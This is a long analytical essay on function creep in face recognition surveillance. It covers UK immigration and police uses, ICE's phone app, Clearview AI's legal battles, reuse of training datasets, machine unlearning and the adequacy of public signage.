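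The October 2026 categories permit operations against overstayers, but nobody has reported one so far. A Home Office spokesperson said the department was "considering further trials", though its documents place the programme in a "formal delivery phase". The department argues that the cameras could help officers find people with less disruption than repeated visits to homes and workplaces.

Tech Times UK simplifies the law when it describes overstaying as a civil matter. Knowingly overstaying is an offence under the Immigration Act 1971, although officials usually remove people without prosecuting them. The more important change is that someone could get onto the list by becoming an overstayer on paper, without anyone having looked at their case. An official or a magistrate has to consider a person's case before making a deportation order or issuing a warrant. A list of overstayers would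 therefore depend much more on the accuracy of the department's records.

Those records may be unreliable. The Home Office introduced a border watchlist system called Helios in October 2024. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), the department had no dedicated way to report inaccurate records and told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to correct a record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer amend the records. A temporary reporting system followed more than a year later. Meanwhile, border staff wrongly detained people for extra checks. The reprimand did not concern face recognition, but a watchlist compiled from similar records would bring the same kind of mistake to railway stations. Kaelynn Narita of the3million,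 a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, wants the Home Office to explain how it finds and corrects errors before it uses the data to target people.

A safeguard can also become inadequate when a system is used in a new place. The first policy called for a false alert rate below one in 1,000. On a ferry with 500 passengers, a system that just met this standard would produce, on average, one false alert every two sailings. At an event with 50,000 people, it could produce 50.

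Under its February policy, Immigration Enforcement could start using live face recognition without buying a system, because it relied on equipment and staff from the Home Office and from a police force that already had the technology.

### Searching photographs that people gave for other reasons

People who want to travel abroad have to give the state a photograph. British police have used face recognition to search the passport database since 2019, according to *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge*, a Biometric Update article about an investigation by Liberty Investigates and the *Telegraph*. Police can also search immigration photographs. Big Brother Watch counted two searches of passport photographs in 2020 and 417 in 2023.

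That is a steep rise from almost nothing, but 417 searches in a year is only about half the number police now run on the Police National Database in a day. The number of people exposed to a search has grown much more than the number of searches, because the police database consists mostly of people officers have arrested, whereas the passport database covers tens of millions of people who have never been in trouble. Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure* reports that, according to the Home Office, police search these photographs only after the event, not for live scanning. It also reports a legal challenge by campaigners.

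Defenders of the searches have a good case in some investigations. If a camera films a murderer whom the police have never arrested, they have no custody photograph of him, and his passport photograph may be the only way to identify him. That would justify searches for serious crimes but gives much less support to searches for minor ones, and the people in the database had no say in either. Gikay (2026), a legal academic who responded to the government's consultation, proposed tiers of authorisation for searching non-police databases, with stricter approval for riskier searches.

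The number of users has grown too. On 28 August, the Home Office (2026) issued guidance to its staff that covers requests from operational teams across the department to search passport and immigration photographs. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the government's plans of December 2025 raised the possibility of police access to more civil databases.

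Police can also keep custody photographs after the reason for taking them has passed. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Met had acted unlawfully by keeping photographs of a woman and a 12-year-old boy who had not been convicted. Unconvicted people have been able to ask for deletion since 2017, but police can still search the photographs of those who don't ask, including people who don't know they can.

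Street footage can be reused in the same way. French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters in October 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a daily digest of surveillance news. An investigation like this needs no new cameras. The police have a strong reason to look for rioters, but the footage also shows everyone else who passed, and the police could search it for some other group in the same way.

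### From vans to lampposts

In April 2026 the judges in Shaun Thompson's case treated the prospect of a network of permanent cameras as speculation. Crow's Nest reports that by October the Met was planning permanent live recognition on Oxford Street, a London shopping street, to begin in December. Although one street is not a network, the force had gone from vans to a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, and then to plans for a permanent site, in little more than a year.

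A permanent camera does not have to run all the time, but a site that ran for twelve hours a day at the rate of the Croydon pilot would count about 20 million passes a year, nearly six times the number of faces the Met scanned across London in 2025. Quiet hours would reduce the figure, and so would a shortage of officers, since an alert achieves little unless somebody is nearby to act on it. At present, the number of available officers probably limits scanning more than any rule does. That limit would weaken if the police started recording where wanted people had passed, so that officers could follow up later.

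Live recognition has also spread to new areas and events. According to Statewatch, Cambridgeshire, Hampshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley police used it for the first time within six months. The Met planned to use it at a football match between Chelsea and Tottenham in October 2026.

### Face scans by phone in the United States

American border officers used face recognition mainly at ports of entry until 2025. In June of that year, reporters learned that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify inside the country. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a leaked email with instructions to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". The agent points a phone at somebody's face, and the app returns the person's biographical details and any deportation order.

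The app works like the British officer's phone search but uses far more photographs. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. The United States has about 340 million residents, so the databases must include several images of many people, or images of many foreign visitors.

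Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app* reports that the Department of Homeland Security keeps the images for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. An American citizen scanned by mistake in 2026 will therefore stay on file until 2041, unlike an innocent passer-by scanned by a British police van. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status, even if a birth certificate contradicts it, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. If agents do treat matches this way, the officer's judgement, which British forces present as the main safeguard, offers very little protection.

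The group of users has also widened. 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* describes a plan to give potentially more than a thousand local police agencies an app for checking immigration status. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) shows that some had access by June 2026. That month, the homeland security secretary acknowledged to Congress that the targets now include protesters.

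### Judging the first step by the later ones

The argument from function creep has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems that recognise faces in public tend to widen.
2. The people whom a system scans get no chance to agree or refuse when it widens.
3. Accepting the first use makes wider uses more likely.
4. So anyone who decides on the first use should count the wider uses against it.

Brey writes that function creep "almost invariably" occurs with new technology, and that regulation can limit it but not wholly prevent it. His evidence for "almost invariably" is thin, since he cites two magazine articles from 2001. The cases from Britain and America are better evidence, but the sample is biased because reporters write about systems whose use has widened and hardly ever about a camera that has done the same job for ten years. Measuring the tendency properly would require listing every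 system that started in, say, 2015 and counting how many are now used more widely.

Brey reaches a milder conclusion than many later critics. He thinks developers and users have a duty to anticipate function creep, and that detailed legal standards could make it less serious. Hartzog and Selinger, who want a ban, think current American law makes mass surveillance nearly inevitable. For example, courts protect the privacy people reasonably expect, so the law could protect people less as they get used to being scanned.

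The claim that the first use makes the others more likely needs the most support, because wider uses might come anyway. It could be true in at least three ways. The first user pays for equipment that others can borrow, as Immigration Enforcement did. Officials can amend an existing policy more easily than they can start a new programme. And the public may get used to being scanned. The British immigration cases support the first two explanations well. The third is plausible, but testing it would require before-and-after surveys in towns with and without cameras.

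Some critics go further and say that a city should judge its first van as if it were already the last camera. That charges the van with harms that might happen without it. A fairer calculation gives the first step only its share:

$$V = b - c - \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,h_i$$

Here $b$ is the benefit of the first use and $c$ is its direct cost. For each wider use $i$, $h_i$ is the net harm it would do, $p_i$ is its probability if the city accepts the first use, and $q_i$ is its probability if the city refuses. Suppose the vans do 4 units of net good and citywide tracking would do 100 units of harm. If the chance of tracking is 30 per cent with the vans and 25 per cent without them, the vans add 5 units of expected harm and the city should refuse them. If the chance without them is 28 per cent, they add only 2 units and the city should accept them. The decision depends on a gap of a few percentage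 points that nobody knows how to measure. A person who thinks citywide tracking would be catastrophic will refuse the vans even if the gap is tiny, and much of the disagreement about bans is about how bad the worst outcome would be.

### When the public votes for more

On Koops's definition, an extension that people openly choose isn't function creep, because they have discussed the change. Tampa came close to meeting that standard on its second attempt. The city council approved the system in May 2001 without a public hearing, and some members later claimed they hadn't realised what they had voted for. After a hearing in June, they voted again and split 3–3, and the mayor decided in favour. In August, two members moved to cancel the contract and lost 4–2.

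No British extension has been through anything like that. Parliament didn't vote on the passport searches, which journalists and campaigners uncovered, or on the immigration watchlists. The Home Office did publish its immigration policy, but the documents disappeared from the government's website on 5 November 2026, a day after press coverage of the plans, according to the opinion piece *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026).

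Even an open vote wouldn't fully prevent function creep, because councillors would compare each proposal with the system already in place. Councillors who would never have gone from no cameras to permanent ones in a single vote might accept a few vans, then fixed cameras, then longer hours, as a series of small additions. If permission expired every few years, they would at least have to vote on the whole system again.

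### Whether limits hold

Another reply is that the law can set limits and someone can enforce them. The government promised this on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for a statute with specific powers and duties, and for an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Enforcement has worked before, when South Wales Police had to tighten their rules after losing in court to Edward Bridges.

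However, a regulator enforces the current rules. Immigration Enforcement could have obeyed every version of its policy and still moved from deportees to overstayers within a year. The February version says the document will evolve to reflect, among other things, "accepted use", which would let the rules change to match the practice they are supposed to limit. A closed list of purposes in an Act of Parliament would be much harder to change, because ministers would need Parliament to vote for it. The planned statute could widen use as well as restrict it, since it is meant to cover law enforcement "and other public bodies".

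Houwing (2020), in *Stop the Creep of Biometric Surveillance Technology*, doubts that limiting face recognition to even a short list of purposes would stop its use from spreading. A law might allow it only against terrorism, but governments decide who counts as a terrorist, and she notes that they have applied the label to non-violent campaign groups. The same objection applies to a ban with exceptions. She is also wary of a moratorium, which many critics prefer to a ban. She argues that companies would use the time to lobby and develop products, campaigners would tire, and the public would get used to the idea. Houwing, who worked for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, argues instead for strict enforcement of existing European law, with an explicit ban to make its meaning clear.

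### Whether the argument proves too much

A sceptic may say that if function creep is a reason to reject face recognition, it is a reason to reject all police equipment. Police have found new uses for most of their equipment. For example, they got radios and cars for one set of jobs and soon used them for others, and few people think cities should have refused patrol cars for that reason.

The formula suggests an answer, because the argument's strength depends on how harmful the later uses would be and how much the first use affects their likelihood. A patrol car can't follow everyone in a city, and each new use of it takes a driver. But most of what wider uses of face recognition require is already in place, since the state has the photographs and councils have the cameras. In Tampa, police needed only software to turn three-year-old cameras into a system that checked every face against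 30,000 images. The argument does apply to number plate readers, which also check everybody and cost little to extend, and most people who find it persuasive about faces would probably accept that.

### Systems that shrank

In October 2026 some American towns were getting rid of plate readers. Crow's Nest lists several decisions, mostly about cameras from the company Flock Safety. Delavan, Wisconsin, cancelled its contract and removed nine cameras, the council in Poughkeepsie, New York, voted to cancel its contracts, and Appleton, Wisconsin, banned plate readers. These towns already had plate readers and people there had had time to get used to them, so the decisions are good evidence that habit does not always make people accept more.

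Some face recognition systems have been scaled back too, for less encouraging reasons. Tampa's police dropped theirs in August 2003 because it had produced no arrests and no positive identifications in two years. Better software has removed that obstacle, so a system that works as the Met's does is unlikely to be dropped as Tampa's was. Shops have been quicker to give up face recognition under pressure. Bunnings and Kmart stopped scanning after a backlash, and two decades earlier the bookseller Borders dropped a British trial aimed at shoplifters when human rights groups protested. Shops can lose customers to competitors, so they have a reason to respond to objections that police forces lack.

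Police access to face recognition may continue after a particular app disappears. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement* records that an app US border officials had offered to local police was gone from Google's app store by 5 December 2025, about five weeks after its launch. Nobody gave a reason, and by the following June some local police had access to an ICE app.

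The largest reversal in Britain concerned DNA. Parliament allowed police in 2001 to keep samples from acquitted people, and in 2003 to take them from almost anyone they arrested. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that keeping the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people indefinitely violated Article 8. One of the two men who brought the case was 11 when police arrested him. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the authorities then deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles. The new law did not cover custody photographs.

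## Reuse of face images in search engines and training data

The police took the custody photographs themselves, but companies and researchers have also built face recognition on pictures that other people took or posted for another reason, such as wedding photographs, staff pages and a café's webcam footage. Some use the pictures to build a search engine that finds a stranger's name from their face, which exposes the people pictured. Others use them to train software to detect, follow or recognise people, which mostly makes the software work better on everyone else.

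### How a face search engine works

The American company Clearview AI runs the best-known engine. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a ruling in the company's dispute with the British data protection regulator, describes these steps:

1. Programs called crawlers copy images of faces from public web pages, along with related data.
2. Software computes a template from each face.
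3. Clearview stores the picture and its template in a searchable database.
4. A customer uploads a photograph of somebody, and the system looks for similar templates.
5. The customer gets a report with the closest pictures and the data that came with them.

The database doesn't need to hold names, because the linked web pages contain them. The links can also reveal a person's friends, politics and religion, as American appeal judges noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (FindLaw).

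Clearview says it has more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6 imply about one false match in 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 60 billion images would return about 1,000 pictures of the wrong people. Clearview uses different software, and web photographs are often clearer than street video, so it may return far fewer. Even so, a larger collection contains more lookalikes, so a resemblance found among billions of faces is weaker evidence than one found among a few hundred.

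Clearview once sold searches to private companies, but since 2022 at the latest, when it settled a lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union, its customers have been American government agencies and their contractors. PimEyes, a rival, sells searches to anyone for a small fee. Privacy experts believe the company is registered in Belize, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. PimEyes told IrpiMedia that it doesn't process biometric data and only indexes photos to find similar content. That is hard to believe, because the site can find different pictures of the same person. In 2022 the New York Times tested it on a dozen of its journalists, with their agreement, and it found pictures of all of them, including some taken in sunglasses or a mask.

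### Naming a stranger in the street

Anyone with a phone can photograph a woman on a train, upload the picture to a face search engine and perhaps learn her name before she gets off. She may notice the phone, but she is much less likely to notice someone photographing her with camera glasses.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a system called I-XRAY from parts that anyone could buy. Someone wearing Meta's Ray-Ban glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a computer detected faces in the stream. PimEyes found web pages showing the same face, a language model picked out a likely name from those pages, and a people-search site supplied details such as a home address. The results appeared on the wearer's phone. The students tried the system on strangers but did not release the code, because they meant the project as a warning.

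Meta has itself considered adding face recognition to the glasses. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was planning a feature, known internally as "Name Tag", and might release it that year. Meta was weighing whether the glasses should name only people connected to the wearer on its services, or also people with public accounts on a site such as Instagram. Including public accounts would let a wearer name people she had never met, rather than mostly people she could already recognize.

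Police vans with face recognition identify only people on a watchlist, but glasses linked to a face search engine could identify anyone with a picture online. The law on police watchlists doesn't cover this use, and the wearer isn't supervised as a police officer would be.

### Whether published photographs are free to use

Companies that collect faces from the web argue that anyone may look at a public page, so a program may too, and that people who wanted to keep a picture private shouldn't have published it. Clearview made a legal form of this argument in Canada, where it said it didn't need consent because the photographs were publicly available.

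The argument assumes that the people in the pictures published them, which is often untrue. A friend may have posted a photograph from a wedding, or a newspaper may have published one from a march. Even where people did post their own pictures, the test under contextual integrity is whether the new flow of information follows the norms of the setting the pictures came from. A staff page lets a customer who knows the firm see who works there. With a face search, someone who has seen only an employee's face can find out where she works. The search can also show the staff page alongside her dating profile and a picture from a church picnic, which she may have kept separate on purpose.

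The best reply is that ordinary search engines also combine information from different settings. Searching for a name on Google can turn up the same staff page and picnic photo, and most people have come to accept that. But the searcher has to know the name first, and people can withhold their name from a stranger more easily than their face. If people came to accept face search as widely as name search, the objection would have to rest on what they lose by it, mainly obscurity in the street.

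Some face searches pass the test, such as a woman searching her own face to find intimate pictures that a former partner posted. PimEyes promotes this kind of use, and could limit people to it by running a search only if a live selfie matched the uploaded photograph. That check would block a system like I-XRAY, but it wouldn't satisfy people who object to the company holding their templates at all.

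Courts have disagreed about whether companies can defend reusing face images on the grounds that they were already public. In British Columbia, judges agreed with the privacy commissioner that social media profiles don't count as "publicly available" under the province's law, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban*. In Alberta, a judge held in 2025 that the province's own exception for public information was so narrow that it infringed freedom of expression. The law firm BLG (2026) says that judgment opens the door to data scraping and AI training. In the United States, appeal judges called one of the claims against Clearview speculative because nobody had accused the company of hacking or trickery, only of copying photographs that were already public.

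### What regulators have achieved against Clearview

Four European regulators have fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million, and France added €5.2 million when the company ignored its order. Solomon found in April 2025 that the company had paid none of the fines and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data. Clearview has no office or assets in the European Union to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect the fines. Greek officials tried to serve their decision through the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. One official said the regulator had aimed to "name and shame" and didn't expect payment.

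| Place | Decision against Clearview | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| France | €20 million fine (2022), €5.2 million penalty (2023) | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Italy | €20 million fine (2022) | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million fine (2022) | Unpaid; tax authority can't collect |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine (2024) | Unpaid in April 2025; regulator looking into directors' personal liability |
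| Austria | Order to delete data (2023) | Criminal complaint by campaigners, October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice (2022) | Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 |
| British Columbia | Order to stop collecting and to delete (2021) | Upheld February 2026; Clearview asked Canada's Supreme Court to hear the case |
| Alberta | Similar order (2021) | Court of Appeal ruled against Clearview, December 2026 |
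| Quebec | Similar order (2021) | Court decision against Clearview in 2026 |
| Australia | Order to stop collecting and to delete (2021) | Regulator dropped enforcement, August 2024 |
| United States | Ban on most private sales (2022) | Appeal court set aside a separate class settlement, July 2026 |

The privacy group noyb, which wants executives to face personal liability, filed the Austrian complaint. It relies on a section of Austrian law that makes some data protection breaches a crime, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. A criminal case might affect individuals who travel to Europe more than a fine affects a company with no money there.

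In Britain the argument has so far been about whether the regulator could act. The First-tier Tribunal sided with Clearview in 2023. It accepted that the company's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, but held that the law didn't apply because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*. The Upper Tribunal overturned this decision in October 2025. It also held that "behavioural monitoring" can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for someone else to use later, even if no human is watching. That conflicts with Ryberg's view that surveillance wrongs people only through misuse.

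Clearview appealed, and at a three-day hearing that began on 19 October 2026 it denied that it monitors anyone and argued that British law doesn't cover its work because it serves foreign states. The campaign group Privacy International replied that a private company can't rely on its customers' immunity, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The judges appear not to have ruled by early December. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has yet to consider whether the fine itself was justified.

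Clearview's most practical defence against orders to delete residents' images is that it can't comply. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person lives in France. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that a deletion order could end its business. Ton-That's point has some merit, but in litigation in Illinois the company agreed to stop acquiring residents' faces and to block searches of those it had. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it couldn't do the same there and, according to Canadian Lawyer, didn't say why. Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply* (2025) explains that the order there required only "best efforts" at deletion. Clearview could start with pictures from local websites and delete doubtful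 cases too, though it would lose some pictures it was entitled to keep.

Canadian courts have been the least receptive to these arguments. British Columbia's appeal judges held that the province's law applies to Clearview because its business has a real and substantial connection there, according to Osler. Mach (2026), in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*, describes the Alberta decision as another blow after similar ones in Quebec and British Columbia. These rulings do not yet show that Clearview has removed any Canadian's picture from its database.

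American claimants suing Clearview agreed to a settlement that offered money rather than deletion of their images. Under the terms a judge approved in March 2025, they would have received the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. The stake was worth about $52 million at a January 2024 valuation. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If all 340 million people in the country had qualified and claimed, a share would have been worth about seven cents before lawyers' fees. Few people claim in such cases, so actual payments would have been larger. Claimants would also have profited from the growth of the business they were suing. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* gives this as one reason for the consumer group's objection on behalf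 of two class members.

In July 2026 the appeal court set the settlement aside because nobody had represented the people who would get one share. It did not object in principle to the equity stake or to letting Clearview continue operating. The mediator had said that the company couldn't pay a judgment in the tens of millions, so a win at trial might have brought claimants very little. The ACLU's earlier settlement therefore remains the main American limit on Clearview. It bars the company from serving most private customers and lets Illinois residents opt out.

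### A campus and a café

Researchers who train software on images of passers-by usually aren't trying to identify them. On 19 March 2014, a team at Duke University in North Carolina recorded the campus with eight cameras for 85 minutes each, to test software that follows a person from camera to camera. They marked the paths of more than 2,700 people and published the footage in 2016 as Duke MTMC (multi-target, multi-camera). Other researchers cut it into 36,411 small pictures of 1,812 pedestrians, which became a standard test for re-identification, the task of spotting the same person on another camera without knowing their name.

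The Brainwash dataset consists of webcam images from a San Francisco café and laundrette of the same name. In late 2014, researchers connected with Stanford University saved a frame about every 100 seconds, collecting 11,917 images. They drew a box around each head they could see, about 91,000 in all, to train software to find people in crowded scenes. Researchers at a Chinese military university later used the images. Customers may have known that strangers could watch the café through the webcam, but they had little reason to expect this use.

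The artist and researcher Adam Harvey traced where both datasets had gone. The Financial Times covered the subject in 2019, and by June both had disappeared from their official sites. Duke said the team had broken the terms of its ethics approval by filming outdoors and letting anyone download the footage. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised to the people he had recorded.

Withdrawal did not stop people using the pictures. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited Duke MTMC or one of two other face and person datasets. Researchers were still using Duke's footage after its withdrawal, mostly through derived versions that other people hosted, and some copies came with no mention of the withdrawal. The team also found models online whose licences allowed commercial use, although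 the face data behind them was restricted to research. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues looked at a wider group of withdrawn datasets in 2022 and found no standard way of announcing that a dataset had been withdrawn or why. They proposed a public register. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has since told authors to check whether a dataset's creators have withdrawn it. This helps prevent honest mistakes, but a conference can't make a company delete its copy.

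A student filmed crossing the campus in 2014 is unlikely to have lost her job or her anonymity because of it, since the software learned to follow people in general. Part of her complaint is that she helped to build a tracking tool without being asked, though some people won't mind that much. The larger risk comes from copies of the footage. Anyone who has a clear enough picture of her can now put it into a face search engine, which hardly anyone could have done when she was filmed.

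### From research papers to surveillance patents

One campus dataset is weak evidence of where such research generally leads. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues tried to measure this in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in Nature in June 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers published at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2021, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and searched the rest automatically for surveillance-related language.

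In a sample of papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people, most often about bodies or body parts. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Some papers called people "objects" and never mentioned that the method would be used on humans.

The conference also published several times as many papers in the 2010s, so growth in the field explains part of the fivefold rise. A patent may never become a product, and it may cite a paper only as background. The study is better evidence that work on recognising people is ordinary in computer vision than that any one dataset led to a particular street camera. It does weaken the defence that Duke's footage was "only research", because patents regularly draw on research of this kind.

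### Why deleting the photographs doesn't undo the training

The operator of a face search engine can easily delete a person's pictures and face templates from its database, provided it can find them. Keeping the person out is harder, because the engine's crawlers may collect the same pictures again. To block them, the operator needs to keep some data it can use to recognise the person's face.

A trained model has no such entries. During training, the computer shows the network an example $x_t$, measures the error $\ell$ and adjusts all the model's numbers, or weights, $\theta$ slightly to reduce it:

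$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the tenth photograph affects what the network learns from every later photograph. An engineer can't remove the tenth photograph's effect afterwards without working out how all the later steps would have gone without it.

The sure way to remove a photograph's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it, which takes a lot of computation if the model is large. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. With 20 parts, removing one photograph means retraining only one of the 20 models. This advantage shrinks quickly as deletion requests increase. If 60 people each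 ask for one photograph to be deleted, and the photographs are scattered at random, about 19 of the 20 models will need retraining. Other methods adjust a trained model's weights to imitate a model that was never trained on the photograph, but it is hard to prove that they have worked.

Regulators can order a company to delete a face recognition model as well as the images used to train it. Everalbum had used customers' pictures from its photo storage app to develop face recognition, and in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered it to delete the resulting models and algorithms, along with the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. In 2023 the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, to delete its face images and any algorithms built from them. It also barred the chain from using face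 recognition for security for five years.

Orders that cover only the data let a company keep any model it trained on that data. The order in British Columbia, for example, covers Clearview's images and biometric identifiers. Facebook similarly kept the underlying software when it shut its face recognition system in 2021, although it deleted the templates of more than a billion people. Deleting a model works best when a company still controls the only copy. A university whose dataset has been on the web for three years no longer has that control.

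### Fairer software and more faces

Better-balanced training data could reduce errors of the kind the National Physical Laboratory found at low thresholds, but that data has to be collected. In *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, Xiang (2022), who leads AI ethics at Sony, argues that privacy and fairness campaigners tend to overlook a conflict between people's wish to be "unseen" by AI and their wish not to be "mis-seen" by it. She argues that staying out of the data doesn't protect anyone, because police have used software on Black people even though it recognised them less reliably. Nijeer Parks, a Black man from New Jersey, spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a false match.

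IBM ran into the conflict that same year, when its researchers released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million pictures meant to make recognition software less biased. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, under licences that covered the photographers' copyright but not the consent of the people shown. Some of the people shown sued IBM, and later Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the set. Judging whether a collection is diverse raises more problems. IBM's team measured skin colour and the proportions of faces, while for another dataset, FairFace, paid online workers guessed each person's race, gender and age. Pictures on which no two workers agreed were discarded, which may have removed the people who fitted the categories least well.

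Opponents of police face recognition argue that nobody needs fairer data for a system that shouldn't exist. Xiang accepts this for policing, where a ban would resolve the conflict, but points out that the argument doesn't apply to self-driving cars, which have to detect pedestrians of every skin colour. For such uses she considers trusted outside bodies to hold the data, synthetic face images, collection with informed consent, and a legal right not to be disproportionately mis-seen.

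Consent is more realistic for testing software than for training it. Training can take millions of pictures, but a test can detect a large bias with a few hundred people from each group. If software misses 10 per cent of faces in a group, a test on 400 people will usually estimate that rate to within three percentage points. Xiang and colleagues at Sony showed in Nature in November 2025 that a company can collect such a test set openly. Their Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who agreed to take part, were paid and can withdraw. With an average of about 24 people per country or area, the set is too small to measure bias reliably for most individual countries. A larger one would cost more than copying pictures from Flickr.

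## Telling the public: signs, registers and disclosure

The people in Sony's test set knew who was collecting their pictures and why, but people who walk past a street camera usually know much less. Police who scan them without consent can still tell them about it, and the law expects them to. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, sent in February 2026, includes transparency among the basic requirements for police use of face recognition.

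Operators often respond to criticism by pointing to what they have published. This answers the critics only if the information reached the people who needed it. At least five groups need information, and they need different things at different times.

| Who | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | That cameras are scanning faces, who runs them, why, how long the data lasts and how to avoid them | Before entering the scanned area |
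| Person stopped after an alert | That software prompted the stop, and how to challenge it | During the stop |
| Accused in a criminal case | That a face search produced their name, and how reliable it was | In time to prepare a defence |
| Public at large | Where the cameras are, under what rules, at what cost and with what results | Before officials start or extend a scheme |
| Overseer, such as a regulator, court or council | The reasons for each operation, the risk assessments, the tests for bias and the system's logs | Before use, and whenever they ask |

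Being open with one of these groups does little for the others. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes how the Met let visiting regulators and politicians, some of them vocal opponents, into its control room. Yet one morning in December 2018, the force placed its signs at Cambridge Circus, a busy London junction, where pedestrians reached them only after the cameras had filmed their faces. In the United States, many police departments say publicly that they use face recognition but don't tell the people they arrest with its help.

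### Seven seconds to read a sign

If a sign is legible from 10 metres, a woman walking towards it at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second has about seven seconds to learn from it who is scanning her, why, and how long they will keep the result.

Adults read roughly four words a second, so a pedestrian who has seven seconds between a sign becoming legible and passing it can read about 28 words if she notices it immediately. If she notices it two seconds late, she can read about 20. "Police live facial recognition. We are looking for wanted people. We delete your face at once unless it matches our list" has 21 words, and it leaves out which force is scanning, what the people on the list have done, how to complain and where the scanned area begins. If other pedestrians hide the sign until she is four metres away, she has time for about 11 words. A longer text on a board of the same size needs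 smaller letters, which people can read only from closer up, so they also have less time to read it.

She also needs time to act on what she has read. If the sign is legible from $d$ metres and stands $g$ metres in front of the scanned area, someone walking at speed $v$ has

$$t = \frac{d+g}{v}$$

seconds before the cameras reach her. With the sign at the edge of the area, that is the same seven seconds. Moving it 50 metres further out gives her about 43 seconds, which costs the police almost nothing. But people enter an open square from many directions, so the police need a sign on every approach, and someone who comes out of a shop inside the ring of signs won't pass any of them. South Wales Police's practice was to put notices on their vans and about 100 metres away, but Edward Bridges still said that he hadn't seen one.

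Signs may go unnoticed even in airports, where people queue and have time to read. Tamir Israel, a Canadian lawyer, told MPs that travellers at Toronto's Pearson airport don't necessarily realise that a customs machine is scanning their faces. American airports had to offer an opt-out, but he said the signs were "hidden in the corner", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

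The fullest evidence on street signs comes from Fussey and Murray's study. They watched the last six of the Met's ten trials from start to finish, sat in the control room, attended briefings and debriefings, and talked to officers on the street. They also photographed the signs, read the force's documents, and interviewed regulators and campaigners. The Met saw a draft and chose not to reply.

The signs stood outside the cameras' view, except on that morning at Cambridge Circus. Even so, people walked into the cameras' view within a few seconds of reaching a sign. Some signs were close to the ground and easy to miss, and Leicester Square had plenty of other things to look at.

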